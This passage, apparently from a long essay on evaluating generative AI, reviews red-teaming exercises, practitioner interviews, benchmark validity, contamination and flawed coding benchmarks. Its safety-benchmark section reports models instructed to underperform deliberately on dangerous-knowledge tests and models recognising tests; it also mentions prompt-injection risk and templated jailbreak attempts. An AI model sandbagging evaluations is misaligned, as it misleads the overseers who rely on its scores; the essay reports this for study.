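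OpenAI told Quartz that it would keep "evolving our approach as we learn more about how our tools are used." Proof News put the same questions to the models again in mid-March and still got inaccurate answers at what it called "alarming rates", according to *Leading AI Companies Fail to Address Problems With Inaccurate Election Information*. Although two months is a short time to retrain a model, the companies had enough time to add a filter that sends voters to an official website.

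Later in the campaign, Proof News asked mostly newer models about false claims concerning the presidential candidates. Proof News' *AI Models Generate Misinformation about Presidential Candidates* reports that the models answered 70% of these queries clearly and correctly. This doesn't prove that the models had improved, because the questions were different. The first test was also only in English. In a second report, listed by the Institute for Advanced Study, the AI Democracy Projects found that models faltered on election questions in Spanish. The models in the first test are now more than two years old, so their error rates are weak evidence of how current models perform.

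The election test still shows that a small group with the right knowledge can find a model's errors. An election official can recognize a wrong answer about voting rules without understanding how a language model works. The questions were also plain, so the failures were closer to what the public might encounter than most results from DEF CON.

### Greenwood and the limits of a one-day event

SeedAI and Black Tech Street held the third event in Greenwood, a district of Tulsa. They called it "purple-teaming", a term for collaborative rather than adversarial testing. Participants tried to make models fail, but they also explored how AI might be useful in Black people's lives. In one challenge, they used a language model to plan a business launch, including finances, marketing and a product roadmap.

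One participant asked a model about the oral history of Oscarville, a Black neighborhood in Georgia that was flooded to create Lake Lanier. The model couldn't answer. A student at DEF CON had similarly asked about her small home town in India and got only a general reply. Neither needed technical skill to expose the gap, because they knew about places that the internet, and therefore a model's training data, covers poorly.

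Singh and colleagues report no scores from Greenwood, so it is hard to judge how well it worked as a test. One participant, who chose the name Whistledown, criticized its approach to education. Whistledown said that most people in the room had started at "level zero to level one" and that the event gave them too much too quickly: "It's kind of hard to give caviar to a baby." Whistledown wanted organizers to begin with the basics and build up gradually, which would take more than one event.

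The students from DEF CON were more positive but had reservations. One, Amari, wanted more people from the Black community to take part, fearing that children elsewhere were already gaining an advantage from chatbots. Another, Zuri, saw a chance to make AI development more equitable but worried about privacy, saying that companies might look generous for listening to communities when on the inside "they're just harvesting data."

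Both views can be correct, since a participant may learn a lot in an afternoon while the developer gets valuable prompts for almost nothing. But Singh and colleagues think this exchange gives the public very little power. People can report what a finished model does wrong but have no say in whether a company should build it or what it should be for. The researchers compare it to flagging a post on social media, where a person's objection becomes one more labeled item in a company's database.

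### The argument over the name

Some of the sharpest disagreements in the interviews were between security professionals and people who work on AI's social harms. Gavin, who worked in cybersecurity, said the security community gets "really salty" when others apply the word red-teaming to fairness, transparency or ethics. Will, the red-teamer who saw his job as telling clients they needed a risk assessment, thought much AI red-teaming looked for ordinary faults that a company should have caught by routine checks, when red teams are "for the stuff you haven't considered."

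People on the other side objected too. Sam, who worked on responsible AI at a company, disliked calling tests for offensive content red-teaming because "it does cast our users as the adversary." Paras said, "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users," and pointed out that testers behave like hostile users even when they want to protect friendly ones.

Singh and colleagues describe these disputes as "boundary-work", a term from the sociology of science for how members of a profession distinguish their work from that of outsiders. They noticed that some practitioners wanted to settle what counts as red-teaming, while others wanted to keep experimenting and let the definition develop. The same person could take either position at different times.

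The researchers prefer experimentation to a strict definition of red-teaming, with good reason, since a definition taken from computer security might exclude the harms they care about most. But as Singh himself has pointed out elsewhere, a company can satisfy a loosely worded requirement by doing almost anything. A regulator could avoid this problem by specifying the work it wants, such as a test of the whole product by people outside the company, without deciding what to call it.

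In the interviews and published research, Singh and colleagues found that people who worked on attacks, disinformation or weapons tended to pay more attention to broad methods such as simulations, while those who worked on harm to ordinary users relied more on prompting the model. One might expect the opposite, with specialists in social harm looking at organizations and specialists in security looking at machines.

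For example, the RAND Corporation asked teams to play attackers planning a biological attack. It compared plans made with and without a language model, so the test measured what the model added to information already available on the internet. In an equivalent test of a welfare chatbot, one group might claim a benefit with its help and another by telephone, and the testers would compare how many in each group received the correct amount. Singh and colleagues suspect that the usual red-team methods are easier to adapt when there is an enemy to imitate.

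### Late in development, and only for big releases

Singh and colleagues report that most of the practitioners thought red-teaming works best after other assessments but before release. Will said it usually comes after all other assessment work and suits organizations whose security is already mature. Pravin, who worked on responsible AI, also preferred to wait, because by then the team knows what the product is for and who will use it.

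Cost also limits how often companies red-team. Jasmine, who worked on AI safety in industry, said that her team red-teamed major releases but not minor updates, because a full exercise for every small change would be very expensive and slow down experiments. Her reasoning makes sense for a single change, but small changes can add up, and users may spend months with a version of a model that no red team has examined.

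How useful a late test is depends on how the developer releases the model. If a company publishes the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior), people can copy them and the company cannot take them back, so Philip, an academic expert on AI policy, thought testing before release was most valuable. If the company keeps the model on its own servers and lets customers connect to it, red-teaming after release is also useful, because the company can still change or withdraw the model.

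David, an academic who audits algorithms, questioned the focus on the period before release. He imagined an image generator that draws only white women when asked for a nurse. The bias is real, but it does little damage if nobody asks for nurses. He wanted testers to imagine likely problems before release and researchers to study the effects on real users afterwards.

A practical difficulty with his proposal is that by the time evidence from real users arrives, some of them have already been harmed. A company might accept that risk for a biased picture of a nurse and correct the problem quickly, but it would need much stronger evidence before releasing a medical chatbot that might recommend the wrong dose.

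### Who is qualified to find a flaw?

Singh and colleagues sort the knowledge that testers bring into three kinds:

- AI expertise means knowing how developers build models and connect them to other software, and so where they are likely to break.
- Domain expertise is knowledge of a field in which people use AI, such as medicine or law.
- Cultural expertise comes from belonging to a social group and knowing what its members find offensive or harmful.

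Zhì, an adviser on AI governance, complained that the industry had stopped respecting expertise in testing. In computer security, Zhì said, testers are "not just random people you picked off the street." They learn the established methods first so that their results are useful to the developer. Zhì thought that companies and their contractors were now recruiting people with no relevant training, and asked why anyone should believe their findings were valid.

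The complaint is strongest where the result depends on skill. If twenty beginners fail to break into a bank's chatbot, the bank has learned very little, because an experienced attacker might succeed in an hour. The complaint is weaker where the tester knows the right answer. The election officials' findings were useful because they knew the law, and the student from India could recognize an empty answer about her own town without any training. An untrained tester can therefore prove that a flaw exists, but if she finds none, that means much less than if an expert finds none.

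AI experts miss some problems too. Paras joked that a customer who paid a billion dollars for a medical system would probably not use it to produce swear words. He worried instead about wrong medical advice, which he couldn't recognize without a doctor's help. Gavin said that as a white, middle-class, middle-aged man he was "really hard to offend", and he didn't know how anyone could design one set of limits that would suit everybody. Testers who know a system well can also become complacent, because they tend to look for failures they have seen before.

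Mixing the three kinds of knowledge seems sensible, but nobody in the study could say what the right mix was. David asked how an organizer would know whether a group of experts covered all the important issues. No list of professions or identities can guarantee that, since one Black tester doesn't speak for all Black users and one doctor doesn't know every branch of medicine. An organizer can at least publish who took part, so readers can see which kinds of knowledge were missing.

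### Secrecy, pay and shortcuts

Companies usually pay outside red-teamers and ask them to sign nondisclosure agreements, which forbid them to reveal what they learn. The interviewees understood that companies are more willing to show an unfinished model to people who have promised to keep quiet, and that some flaws are dangerous to publish before they are fixed.

The agreements were meant to control what the public learned, but they sometimes also kept developers from learning about flaws in their own products. Singh and colleagues found that some contracted red-teamers often decided not to discuss a safety problem with the company that had hired them. They feared that if they later spoke or wrote about the problem in public, the company could accuse them of breaking the contract.

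The researchers don't say how many people did this, and neither side has much reason to publicize it. A contract could remove part of the incentive by letting testers publish after a fixed period, as security researchers often do with software flaws. Philip suggested paying red-teamers from public or philanthropic funds to reduce the conflict of interest. That would help, but the company could still demand secrecy in return for access.

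Ryan, who worked on the security of generative AI, said that the system rewards crowdworkers for fast work over good work. Anthropic had described this happening in its own 2022 project. Some workers wrote a template asking for an insulting word, with blanks for the word's target and first letter, and filled it in over and over. They finished more tasks and earned more, but Anthropic got hundreds of near-copies of the same attack.

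The workers were responding to the way the company paid them, so it would be unfair to blame them. Pravin called unequal pay for such workers in different countries a "human rights issue". Paying by the hour, or paying extra for a new type of failure, might produce better evidence and better working conditions. Either would cost more, and low cost is one of the main reasons companies use crowdworkers.

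If a company hires people from many countries for their different views of what is harmful, it loses that variety when its instructions define harm for them. Pravin said that such instructions erase the workers' values. If the instructions give no definition, the results are hard to compare, as Anthropic's project also showed. Open instructions are better for discovering new harms, and fixed ones for checking whether a known harm has become rarer.

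### Nobody agreed on what should happen next

The interviewees also disagreed about how much weight to give a red team's findings. Paras said, "Nobody is using the red team to prove a system is safe." He compared it to a rapid test for COVID-19, where a negative result doesn't settle much. He said a red team finds a strange example, other staff look for more like it, and a separate measurement stage then determines how serious the problem is.

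Jasmine described a different experience, saying that "red-teaming is our evaluation to some extent", because good evaluations for generative models did not yet exist. Paras himself admitted that what counted as measurement was "completely up for grabs". A company with no reliable second stage may end up using the red team's results to judge whether a model looks ready, even though its staff know it shouldn't. This is probably the interviews' most useful addition to the 2023 brief, because it explains how a careful organization could come to rely too much on a method whose limits it understands.

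The problems a red team finds are also harder to fix than bugs in ordinary software. Zhì said developers have no definitive patch they can install before moving on. Gavin thought the answer was often to change the software around the model rather than the model itself. Companies do this when they add a filter or quietly reword a user's request.

Such a fix can cause new problems. Image generators often drew people in stereotyped ways, so some developers had their systems add words such as "female" or "Black" to requests for a picture of a doctor. Grace, another academic auditor, considered this "a pretty reasonable intervention". But in February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers of several races, and many people blamed a hidden instruction of this type.

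The people who found flaws seldom learned what developers did about them. David took part in a company's exercise and heard that the developers might use the prompts to update their safety filters or revise their content policy, but he never found out whether they did. Will said red-teaming was "kind of a waste of time" for developers who had no process for acting on the results. Emily, who worked on AI safety in industry, wanted companies to publish their findings wherever it was safe. Others feared that companies would choose easier tests if they had to publish the findings.

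Jasmine said she could change a model's data and training objective but had no control over what customers did with it later. Publication wouldn't solve this problem. The people who know how to reduce a harm often work at the company that trains the model, while those with the power to prevent it may work at a hospital or bank that uses it. A red team's report would have to reach both groups and be written so that both can act on it.

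### Red-teaming as a job

In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024), Gillespie, Shaw and two of their Microsoft colleagues ask who does red-teaming and how the work affects them. They compare red-teamers with social media moderators because both deal with hate speech, graphic violence, sexual content, self-harm and child abuse.

The comparison with content moderation suggests how red-teaming could go wrong. Social media companies first relied on their own engineers and other employees, some of whom followed the rule "Feel bad? Take it down." These employees didn't resemble the companies' users around the world, and they often underestimated harm to women and minorities. Later the companies moved much of the work to contractors abroad. Gillespie and colleagues see AI companies making similar choices, although how they employ red-teamers is still changing.

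Their essay and the interviews together describe four main arrangements, each with its own weakness:

| Who does the testing | What they get | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Company employees | A salary and job security | They may be unable to refuse the work or to raise concerns in public |
| Outside experts | A fee, free use of a model, job prospects or prestige | The work is temporary, and secrecy agreements may limit what they say |
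| Crowdworkers | Payment for each task | They have a reason to hurry, and labor protections are hard to enforce |
| Volunteers | Education, company or the chance of a prize | Developers may gain more from the event than the volunteers do |

Emma, an academic whom several companies had hired for red-teaming, told Singh and colleagues that each project improved her expertise. She also recognized that she didn't depend on the money. Temporary contracts without benefits would be much worse for someone who did.

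Organizers of public red-teaming events may need people from a marginalized group to find insults or stereotypes that others would miss. But this can mean asking them to spend an afternoon getting a model to produce abuse about themselves for a company's benefit. Gillespie and colleagues warn that such requests can easily become transactional. Paying people properly and letting them stop at any time would help, but the material would still be unpleasant.

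Gillespie and colleagues also worry about psychological harm to red-teamers, because social media companies overlooked their moderators' well-being for too long. But their essay isn't based on any particular empirical study or on Microsoft's internal information. Singh and colleagues didn't measure red-teamers' well-being either, and refer readers to the essay on that subject. So the two texts give good reasons to look for psychological harm but can't show how common or severe it is.

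The comparison with moderators is also imperfect because moderators review what other people have made, while red-teamers have to think of abusive requests and keep improving them until one works. Red-teaming might be more distressing because the tester helps produce the material, or less distressing because the tester controls the pace and knows that a machine wrote the reply. To find out, researchers would need to follow red-teamers over time, compare them with colleagues in other jobs, and count crowdworkers separately from salaried staff.

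## Why can benchmark scores not show it either?

Data & Society's argument about benchmarks takes up only a few pages of the 2025 report and a passage in a 2024 policy brief. One of the report's authors had earlier written a more philosophical paper on the subject. Most of the detailed evidence comes from other researchers and from the companies whose models are tested.

### Four features that make generative models hard to benchmark

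The practitioners whom Singh and colleagues interviewed gave four reasons why generative models resist benchmarking:

- **Open-ended inputs and outputs.** Pravin, who worked on responsible AI, said that nobody can judge an infinite number of things, so testers have to sort behavior into broad types that they want or don't want.
- **Unknowable training data.** The datasets are too large for anyone to read. Zhì, the governance adviser, said that testers can't clearly separate what a model saw in training from what it didn't.
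- **Flexible uses.** Grace, who audits algorithms, said that without knowing how people will use a model, it is hard to work out "what even is a harm".
- **Exposure to attack.** A language model receives its developer's instructions and the user's text in the same place. Gavin, the cybersecurity specialist, pointed out that a user can therefore disguise a request as an instruction.

The first reason is weaker than it sounds, because a benchmark doesn't need to cover every possible request if its questions are a fair sample of real ones. A pollster can similarly estimate the views of millions of voters from a thousand chosen at random. The other three reasons explain why a fair sample is hard to get. The model may have seen the questions before, a sample of homework requests gives little indication of how the model will perform in a welfare office, and attackers will change their requests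 once they know what the test covers.

Red-teamers face much the same difficulties, since they can't try every request or foresee every use either. The four features make generative models hard to evaluate by any method, so they don't prove that red-teaming is better than benchmarks.

### A system can work as intended and still fail

In the Data & Society brief *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, Oduro and Kneese (2024) warn that an AI system may perform as its designers intended and still fail in the real world, a point they credit to a US government advisory committee on AI. Their main example is Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe's analysis of two crashes involving self-driving cars on public roads. Federal investigators had concluded that both cars had appropriate technical safety measures. The crashes happened because the human operators rarely used those measures or hesitated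 to use them.

An engineer might argue that the failure is technical because a safety feature people hesitate to use is badly designed. That may be true, but the engineer would learn about the hesitation only by watching operators in the car. The car would have scored well in a test without them.

Some failures also take time to notice. Oduro and Kneese describe a study in which University of Washington researchers recorded their own use of generative AI over several months to see how accessible it was. The researchers found subtle prejudice against disabled people in some of the results. Someone could now write benchmark questions about that prejudice, but only because the study had already found it.

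### What IQ tests suggest about AI benchmarks

Borhane Blili-Hamelin, who helped write both the 2023 brief and the 2025 report, had already compared benchmarks with IQ tests in *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2022). Both kinds of test set standard tasks and score the answers, and both sometimes combine the scores into an overall ranking. Psychologists and their critics have argued about IQ tests for decades, and Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li think AI researchers can learn from those arguments.

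The argument starts from the idea that intelligence is a "thick concept", a philosopher's term for a concept that both describes and evaluates. Calling a woman "open-minded", for example, describes how she treats new evidence and also praises her for it. People with different values will draw the boundaries of intelligence in different places, and no amount of data will show which boundary is correct.

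Some psychologists have tried to avoid this problem with Spearman's *g*, a statistical factor that reflects how people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that *g* covers only the most general level of ability. Researchers still disagree about narrower abilities, and they have long worried that *g* itself may change with the set of tasks, which somebody still has to choose.

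According to Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, values affect a benchmark at three points. Its builders choose which tasks matter. They also choose what counts as proof that the test works, and a test that predicts school grades may be poor at predicting other things people care about. Finally, a popular benchmark favors certain kinds of models, so researchers build more of those models, whose success makes the benchmark look more authoritative.

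Values can shape a test without making its scores arbitrary. A driving test reflects a government's view of which skills matter on the road, but a candidate who drives through a red light has still made a real mistake. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li think a value-neutral benchmark is neither possible nor desirable, so they want researchers to consider and record the values behind each benchmark, not to give up benchmarks. Their position paper gives good reasons to ask who chose the tasks, but it includes no experiment, so it can't show how far any particular score is wrong.

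### What does a high score on a science test prove?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people claim it measures. It depends on the claim, so the same spelling test has high construct validity as a measure of spelling but very little as a measure of literary talent.

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, a brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), turn this idea into a procedure for policymakers:

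1. Decide what the claim is about. It may be a criterion, which people can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic. Or it may be a construct, which they can't, such as intelligence.
2. State the claim in full. "This model can serve as a calculator" is a much smaller claim than "this model is intelligent".
3. Check whether the evidence supports that particular claim.

They recommend five checks for the third step. Content validity means the test covers all the relevant cases, and criterion validity means its results agree with an established standard. Construct validity concerns whether the test captures the abstract quality rather than something else, such as skill at taking tests. External validity means the result holds in other settings. Consequential validity concerns what happens when people interpret and use the scores.

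They apply the procedure to GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions so hard that experts with PhDs get only 65% right. They call their scoring subjective, but their reasons are easy to follow:

| Claim based on a high GPQA score | Does the score support it? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | Mostly | Clear guidance on how to interpret the scores |
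| The model can answer graduate-level questions across specialized sciences | Only in part | Other fields, such as medicine and engineering, and questions without a list of answers |
| The model has general reasoning ability | Largely not | More types of reasoning, comparison with other reasoning tests, and tasks outside science |

Answering hard physics questions plausibly requires some ability to reason, at least if the model hasn't seen the questions before. But using this to defend the third claim adds an argument that needs its own evidence, such as results from logic puzzles or real graduate exams.

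Salaudeen and colleagues focus on claims about ability, but they say the procedure also works for claims about risk. A hospital might take a high GPQA score as evidence that a model could safely advise patients. That claim is about safety, which is a construct, and the test fails the first check because it contains no patients. Real patients leave out symptoms, misunderstand replies and don't supply a list of answers to choose from. A medical exam would be closer to the hospital's needs, but it would still leave out the conversation. In one trial of medical advice, people did much worse with a chatbot's help than the chatbot did alone.

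### Nine kinds of trouble

The largest collection of complaints about benchmarks is *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It reviews about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 that focused on the shortcomings of benchmarks, more than half of them from 2023 or later. The researchers started with a 2021 paper by Raji and others, followed its references and the later work that cited it, and did the same for each relevant paper they found.

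This method, known as snowball sampling, helped them find unpublished papers and work from fields that use different vocabulary. The collection was one-sided by design, because they were looking for criticism and by default left out papers that introduce new benchmarks. The review therefore shows how benchmarks fail but not what share of them fail.

They sorted the problems into nine overlapping categories:

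| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Data and documentation | Nobody can trace who made a dataset, or how |
| Construct validity | Bar exam questions stand in for a lawyer's work |
| Social context | Medical benchmarks leave out the tasks that clinicians most want help with |
| Narrow scope | Most benchmarks cover only text, and safety tests are almost all in English |
| Commercial roots | Companies use high scores as marketing |
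| Gaming | A model has already seen the test questions in training |
| Status through citation | Researchers use a benchmark mainly because others do |
| Saturation | Models score so high that the test no longer separates them |
| Unknown dangers | Nobody knows to test for a failure until someone stumbles on it |

A high score can be misleading. One AI model achieved high accuracy at identifying collapsed lungs in X-rays by detecting chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. In a hospital, such a model would be best at finding patients whom doctors had already treated. When researchers removed the images with drains, the model's performance dropped by more than 20%.

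Another problem is contamination, which happens when a model's training data includes the test. In 2023 two researchers gave GPT-4 problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. It regularly solved easy problems posted before September 5, 2021, but none posted after that date. The newer problems presumably weren't harder, so GPT-4 had probably memorized the older answers. Developers rarely help outsiders check for this. In an October 2024 study of 30 models, only nine came with any report of overlap between training and test data.

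Eriksson and colleagues conclude that benchmarks can't currently be the only, or even the main, source of the safety assurances that policymakers want. Their evidence supports this, since a regulator who sees only a score can't tell whether it came from a sound test or one like the X-ray test.

### When the test itself is wrong

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that uses automated tests to check whether a model can fix problems in real software. OpenAI published it in August 2024 as a repaired version of an older benchmark and abandoned it in February 2026, giving its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from flaws in the benchmark.

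OpenAI audited 27.6% of the problems, choosing those that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. If those tests rejected every correct solution except the official one, a perfect programmer who hadn't seen the official fixes could score no more than about 84%, three points above the best model.

OpenAI also found that models had trained on some of the problems and solutions. A model that remembers the official fix will pass a test that rejects other correct answers, so a higher score can reflect memory rather than skill. Rejecting correct answers lowers the score while training on the problems raises it, so nobody can correct it by adding or subtracting a few points.

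OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, then audited that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The company warned that faulty evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the test, since this makes its models' failures look less serious. But it had created one of these benchmarks and recommended the other, so the findings also embarrassed the company.

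A score also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Eriksson and colleagues cite researchers who warn that small changes in prompts, formatting and other details can significantly affect the result. If one harness lets a model keep notes during a long task and another doesn't, the same model might complete many more tasks with the first, and neither score would be wrong. To compare models fairly, a tester needs to use the same harness for all of them, while a developer may want to know what its model can do with the best tools available. A business that builds its own software around the model can't assume it will get either result.

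Even a perfect test has sampling error. If a model gets 80% on GPQA's 448 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 448), or about 1.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of roughly 3.7 points either way. A rival's two-point lead may therefore be due to chance in which questions were chosen, although comparing the two models question by question can narrow the margin. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study of 24 benchmarks, of which no more than ten involved repeated runs or reported whether differences were statistically significant.

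Readers usually can't check these things themselves. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) gathered more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. It found that 96.5% of the model and benchmark pairs were missing at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, and 98.2% had results from only one party. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time. Measures with several reports are a small and perhaps unusual part of the data, but they suggest that many of the unchecked scores would also change if someone else ran the test.

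### Do safety scores measure safety?

Most of the benchmarks described so far measure capability, meaning what a model can do. A high capability score may even be a reason for concern, since a model that knows more chemistry might be more useful to a poisoner. Safety benchmarks measure how a model behaves, such as whether it repeats stereotypes or gives users false information. These are the benchmarks a company would cite to show that its model is safe.

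Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Ren and others, which found that scores on many popular safety benchmarks correlate closely with general capability. Ren's list of benchmarks included GPQA, although it tests scientific knowledge. A company could therefore make its model bigger, get better safety scores and announce progress on safety without having worked on it. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing".

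The benchmarks may still be useful despite the correlation. A more capable model may really give fewer false answers, and its users benefit whatever the cause. But the overall improvement can hide remaining biases and dangers. One remedy would be to compare each model's safety score with those of equally capable models and credit the developer only for the difference.

Other safety benchmarks have trouble defining what they measure. Blodgett and others examined four well-known tests for bias in language models and found that contested ideas such as "stereotype" had no clear definition. This is the same problem as with dissentive risks, but fewer people will notice the disagreement when it is inside an answer key.

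Developers could also manipulate the results. In 2024 researchers instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge, and both did so while keeping their scores on tests of harmless knowledge. A company that wanted to avoid regulation could do the same. Some newer models can also recognize a test without being told.

The best evidence for a safety benchmark would be a study showing that models with better scores cause less harm in use. Neither the European review nor Salaudeen and colleagues' brief reports such a study. It would be difficult to do, because companies hold most of the records and a popular model will generate more complaints simply by having more users. Researchers would need the rate of harm per conversation among similar users doing similar things. Until they have it, nobody can say how much safer a model with a score of 95% is than one with 85%,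 or whether it is safer at all. A very bad score is more informative, because a model that gives dangerous instructions in reply to plain requests on a test will probably give them to the public too.

### The case for keeping benchmarks

A practical advantage of benchmarks over red-teaming is that a developer can run an existing benchmark on every version of a model. A team like Jasmine's, which red-teamed only major releases, could at least use one to check whether a small change had made an old problem worse. Some benchmarks are expensive or slow to run, though. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI, and they note that some evaluations take weeks or months.

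Outsiders can also repeat a benchmark. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, says it reproduced OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4 before running its own comparison of models. This is good evidence that OpenAI hadn't invented its numbers. It doesn't show that the benchmark was sound, because a flawed benchmark can also give repeatable results, and OpenAI's own audit suggests that this one was flawed.

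Scores can also track real progress. Salaudeen and colleagues note that methods that did better on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, tended to produce better models for other tasks too. OpenAI says that SWE-bench Verified gave a strong signal of progress when it was new. Its later failure doesn't mean the early gains weren't real, just as a school exam may be useful for years before the answers leak.

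Flaws in benchmarks are also easier to find than flaws in a private red-teaming exercise. OpenAI could count the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified because it could inspect the problems and tests. Stanford HAI's *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024) scored 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria and provided a checklist for improving them. Quality varied widely, and most benchmarks did worst on implementation, which includes whether the builders had released the code for running the test. Builders can fix many of these faults without new research.

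### Which objections would better benchmarks answer?

Careful builders could remove many of the faults by correcting broken tests, adding languages, asking more questions, and publishing every setting along with the margin of error. Salaudeen and colleagues want developers in critical fields such as healthcare to state, before deployment, which claims their evaluations support and why. This would make exaggerated claims easier to spot, though it wouldn't improve the test itself.

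Contamination is harder to deal with. Builders can keep the questions secret or replace them regularly. But secrecy prevents the kind of inspection that exposed the broken tests in SWE-bench Verified, and new questions make it harder to compare this year's model with last year's. An independent body could solve part of the problem by holding the questions and letting approved auditors inspect them, if people trusted the body and somebody funded it.

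A better benchmark might also attract more gaming. Eriksson and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. If a regulator let companies release any model that passed a certain test, companies would train their models to pass it, and the test's builders would have to keep changing it. Developers might also neglect dangers that the test didn't cover.

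Some objections would apply to even the best benchmark. Its builders could define fairness precisely, but not everyone would agree with their definition. They also couldn't write questions about dangers that nobody has imagined. Eriksson and colleagues therefore suggest drawing on other methods, including red-teaming. A red team can discover a failure, and a benchmark can then track it across model versions.

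But neither method would cover everything that matters to the people a system affects. A welfare office could commission an excellent benchmark built from claimants' real letters, with answers that experienced caseworkers had checked. A high score would be good evidence that the chatbot gives accurate advice about benefits, but, like red-teaming, it would reveal nothing about a closed phone line.

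## What would red-teaming in the public interest look like?

Singh and colleagues use "red-teaming in the public interest" to mean a continuing, shared inquiry into the harm that generative AI does. People outside the AI companies would help decide what counts as harm. Testers would examine the organizations that build and use a system as well as the system's replies, and companies would have to account for what they did with the findings.

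The proposal sets a direction but includes no budget, timetable or draft law. Its most practical part is an appendix listing 12 choices that anyone organizing a red-teaming exercise has to make. Three concern what to test: the target, the purpose and the type of risk. Five concern people: who leads, whether the system's owner agrees, whose expertise matters most, how participants are paid, and whether anyone can join. The other four concern the testers' access to the system, the exercise's scale and format, and how much the organizer publishes.

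### Which public?

Singh and colleagues borrow the philosopher John Dewey's idea that a public is a group of people who organize around a problem that affects them. On this view, a city has many publics. Claimants waiting for housing benefit, the caseworkers who process their claims and the residents who pay for the service could each form one, and they may want different things from a chatbot. Dewey thought democracy should bring such conflicts into the open, where people can judge them. Treating the public interest as a single thing tends to favor those who already have power.

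A public may also know things that experts don't. AIDS activists with no scientific training helped shape research sponsored by the US National Institutes of Health. Luke, an AI safety and governance expert who spoke to the researchers, wanted community college students to test AI because each college deals with local industries and problems that a national exercise would miss.

The researchers ask whether red-teaming treats the public as "an object being secured, or a resource being used". Samantha, an expert on AI risk who had helped organize a public event, thought people didn't want to be involved in the details of AI design: "they just want to be protected." Most airline passengers feel the same way about engines, and engineers can protect them without consulting them because everyone agrees on what a crash is. People often disagree about what an AI system does wrong, and when they do,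 experts can't protect them without learning what they want protection from.

A company that asks the public for input may only be collecting free data, as one of the students at DEF CON suspected. Singh and colleagues want the public to be a stakeholder instead, but they don't say how much power that would give it, which could range from a seat in a focus group to a veto. They criticize public events for letting people judge only finished systems, but their own proposal wouldn't oblige a company to change or cancel a system. This is the proposal's biggest gap, because a company could follow most of it and still ignore what people said.

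### Three older methods that look beyond the model

Singh and colleagues think AI red-teamers rely too much on prompting and should learn from the wider set of methods that military and security teams use. They base this on studies of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which found causes in people's normal working routines. NASA had disregarded evidence that something was wrong before the Challenger launch. The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained this as the "normalization of deviance", in which people gradually come to accept warning signs as normal. Testing a model's replies would not expose a habit like that at an AI company, but a red team might find it by asking who has the power to stop a release and what happened the last time someone tried.

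Each of the three families of methods can examine an organization in its own way:

- Alternative analysis tests a decision, for instance by arguing that a product isn't needed or that a risk rated low is really high.
- A simulation tests how people respond. A hospital's staff might act out a night on which an AI system recommends the wrong dose, and discover that the nurse who notices has nobody to call.
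- A vulnerability probe tests the working system, and it can go beyond prompting to cover everything around the model. Ryan, the practitioner who worked on the security of generative AI, would ask who made a model, what it would be connected to, and whether somebody could secretly replace it with another.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, make a stronger version of this argument from the security side. Two of the three work with ARVA, which co-published the proposal, so the criticism comes from an ally. They argue that testing a finished product misses the original point of red-teaming, which was to challenge a plan before anyone had committed to it. They want red teams to work through seven stages, from a system's inception to retirement, and to keep tests of the model as a separate, narrower activity. At inception, the team would ask whether the problem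 needs AI at all. It might also imagine a system that works perfectly but fails socially or commercially.

This makes sense for an organization deciding whether to buy a chatbot, since a bad idea costs little to drop before anyone signs a contract. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because nobody knows most of the model's future uses at inception. The developer's red team could question the company's plans and choice of data, but a hospital or city that later adopted the model would need its own red team.

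Majumdar and colleagues want managers, lawyers and risk staff to take part alongside engineers. Such people can stop a bad plan early, but they also share their employer's interests. The paper adds that an organization need not address every risk its red team identifies. That is realistic, though people exposed to a risk would reasonably want to know that someone had decided not to address it.

Independence is difficult for any red team, because a team too close to the organization stops challenging it and one too far away gets ignored. Singh and colleagues also mention organizations that cheated by taking certain machines offline before a security test to avoid embarrassing results.

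### How it might work for a city's benefits chatbot

Suppose a city wants a chatbot to tell residents which benefits they can claim. It will buy the chatbot from a vendor that builds on a large developer's model. The city plans to close its telephone line six months after launch. This example is invented, but it follows the usual four steps, from assembling a group to acting on the evidence.

A local legal aid clinic leads the exercise, so that neither the city nor the vendor controls the conclusions. The clinic recruits 40 claimants, including some who speak little English and some who use screen readers. Four caseworkers, a benefits lawyer and two security testers join them.

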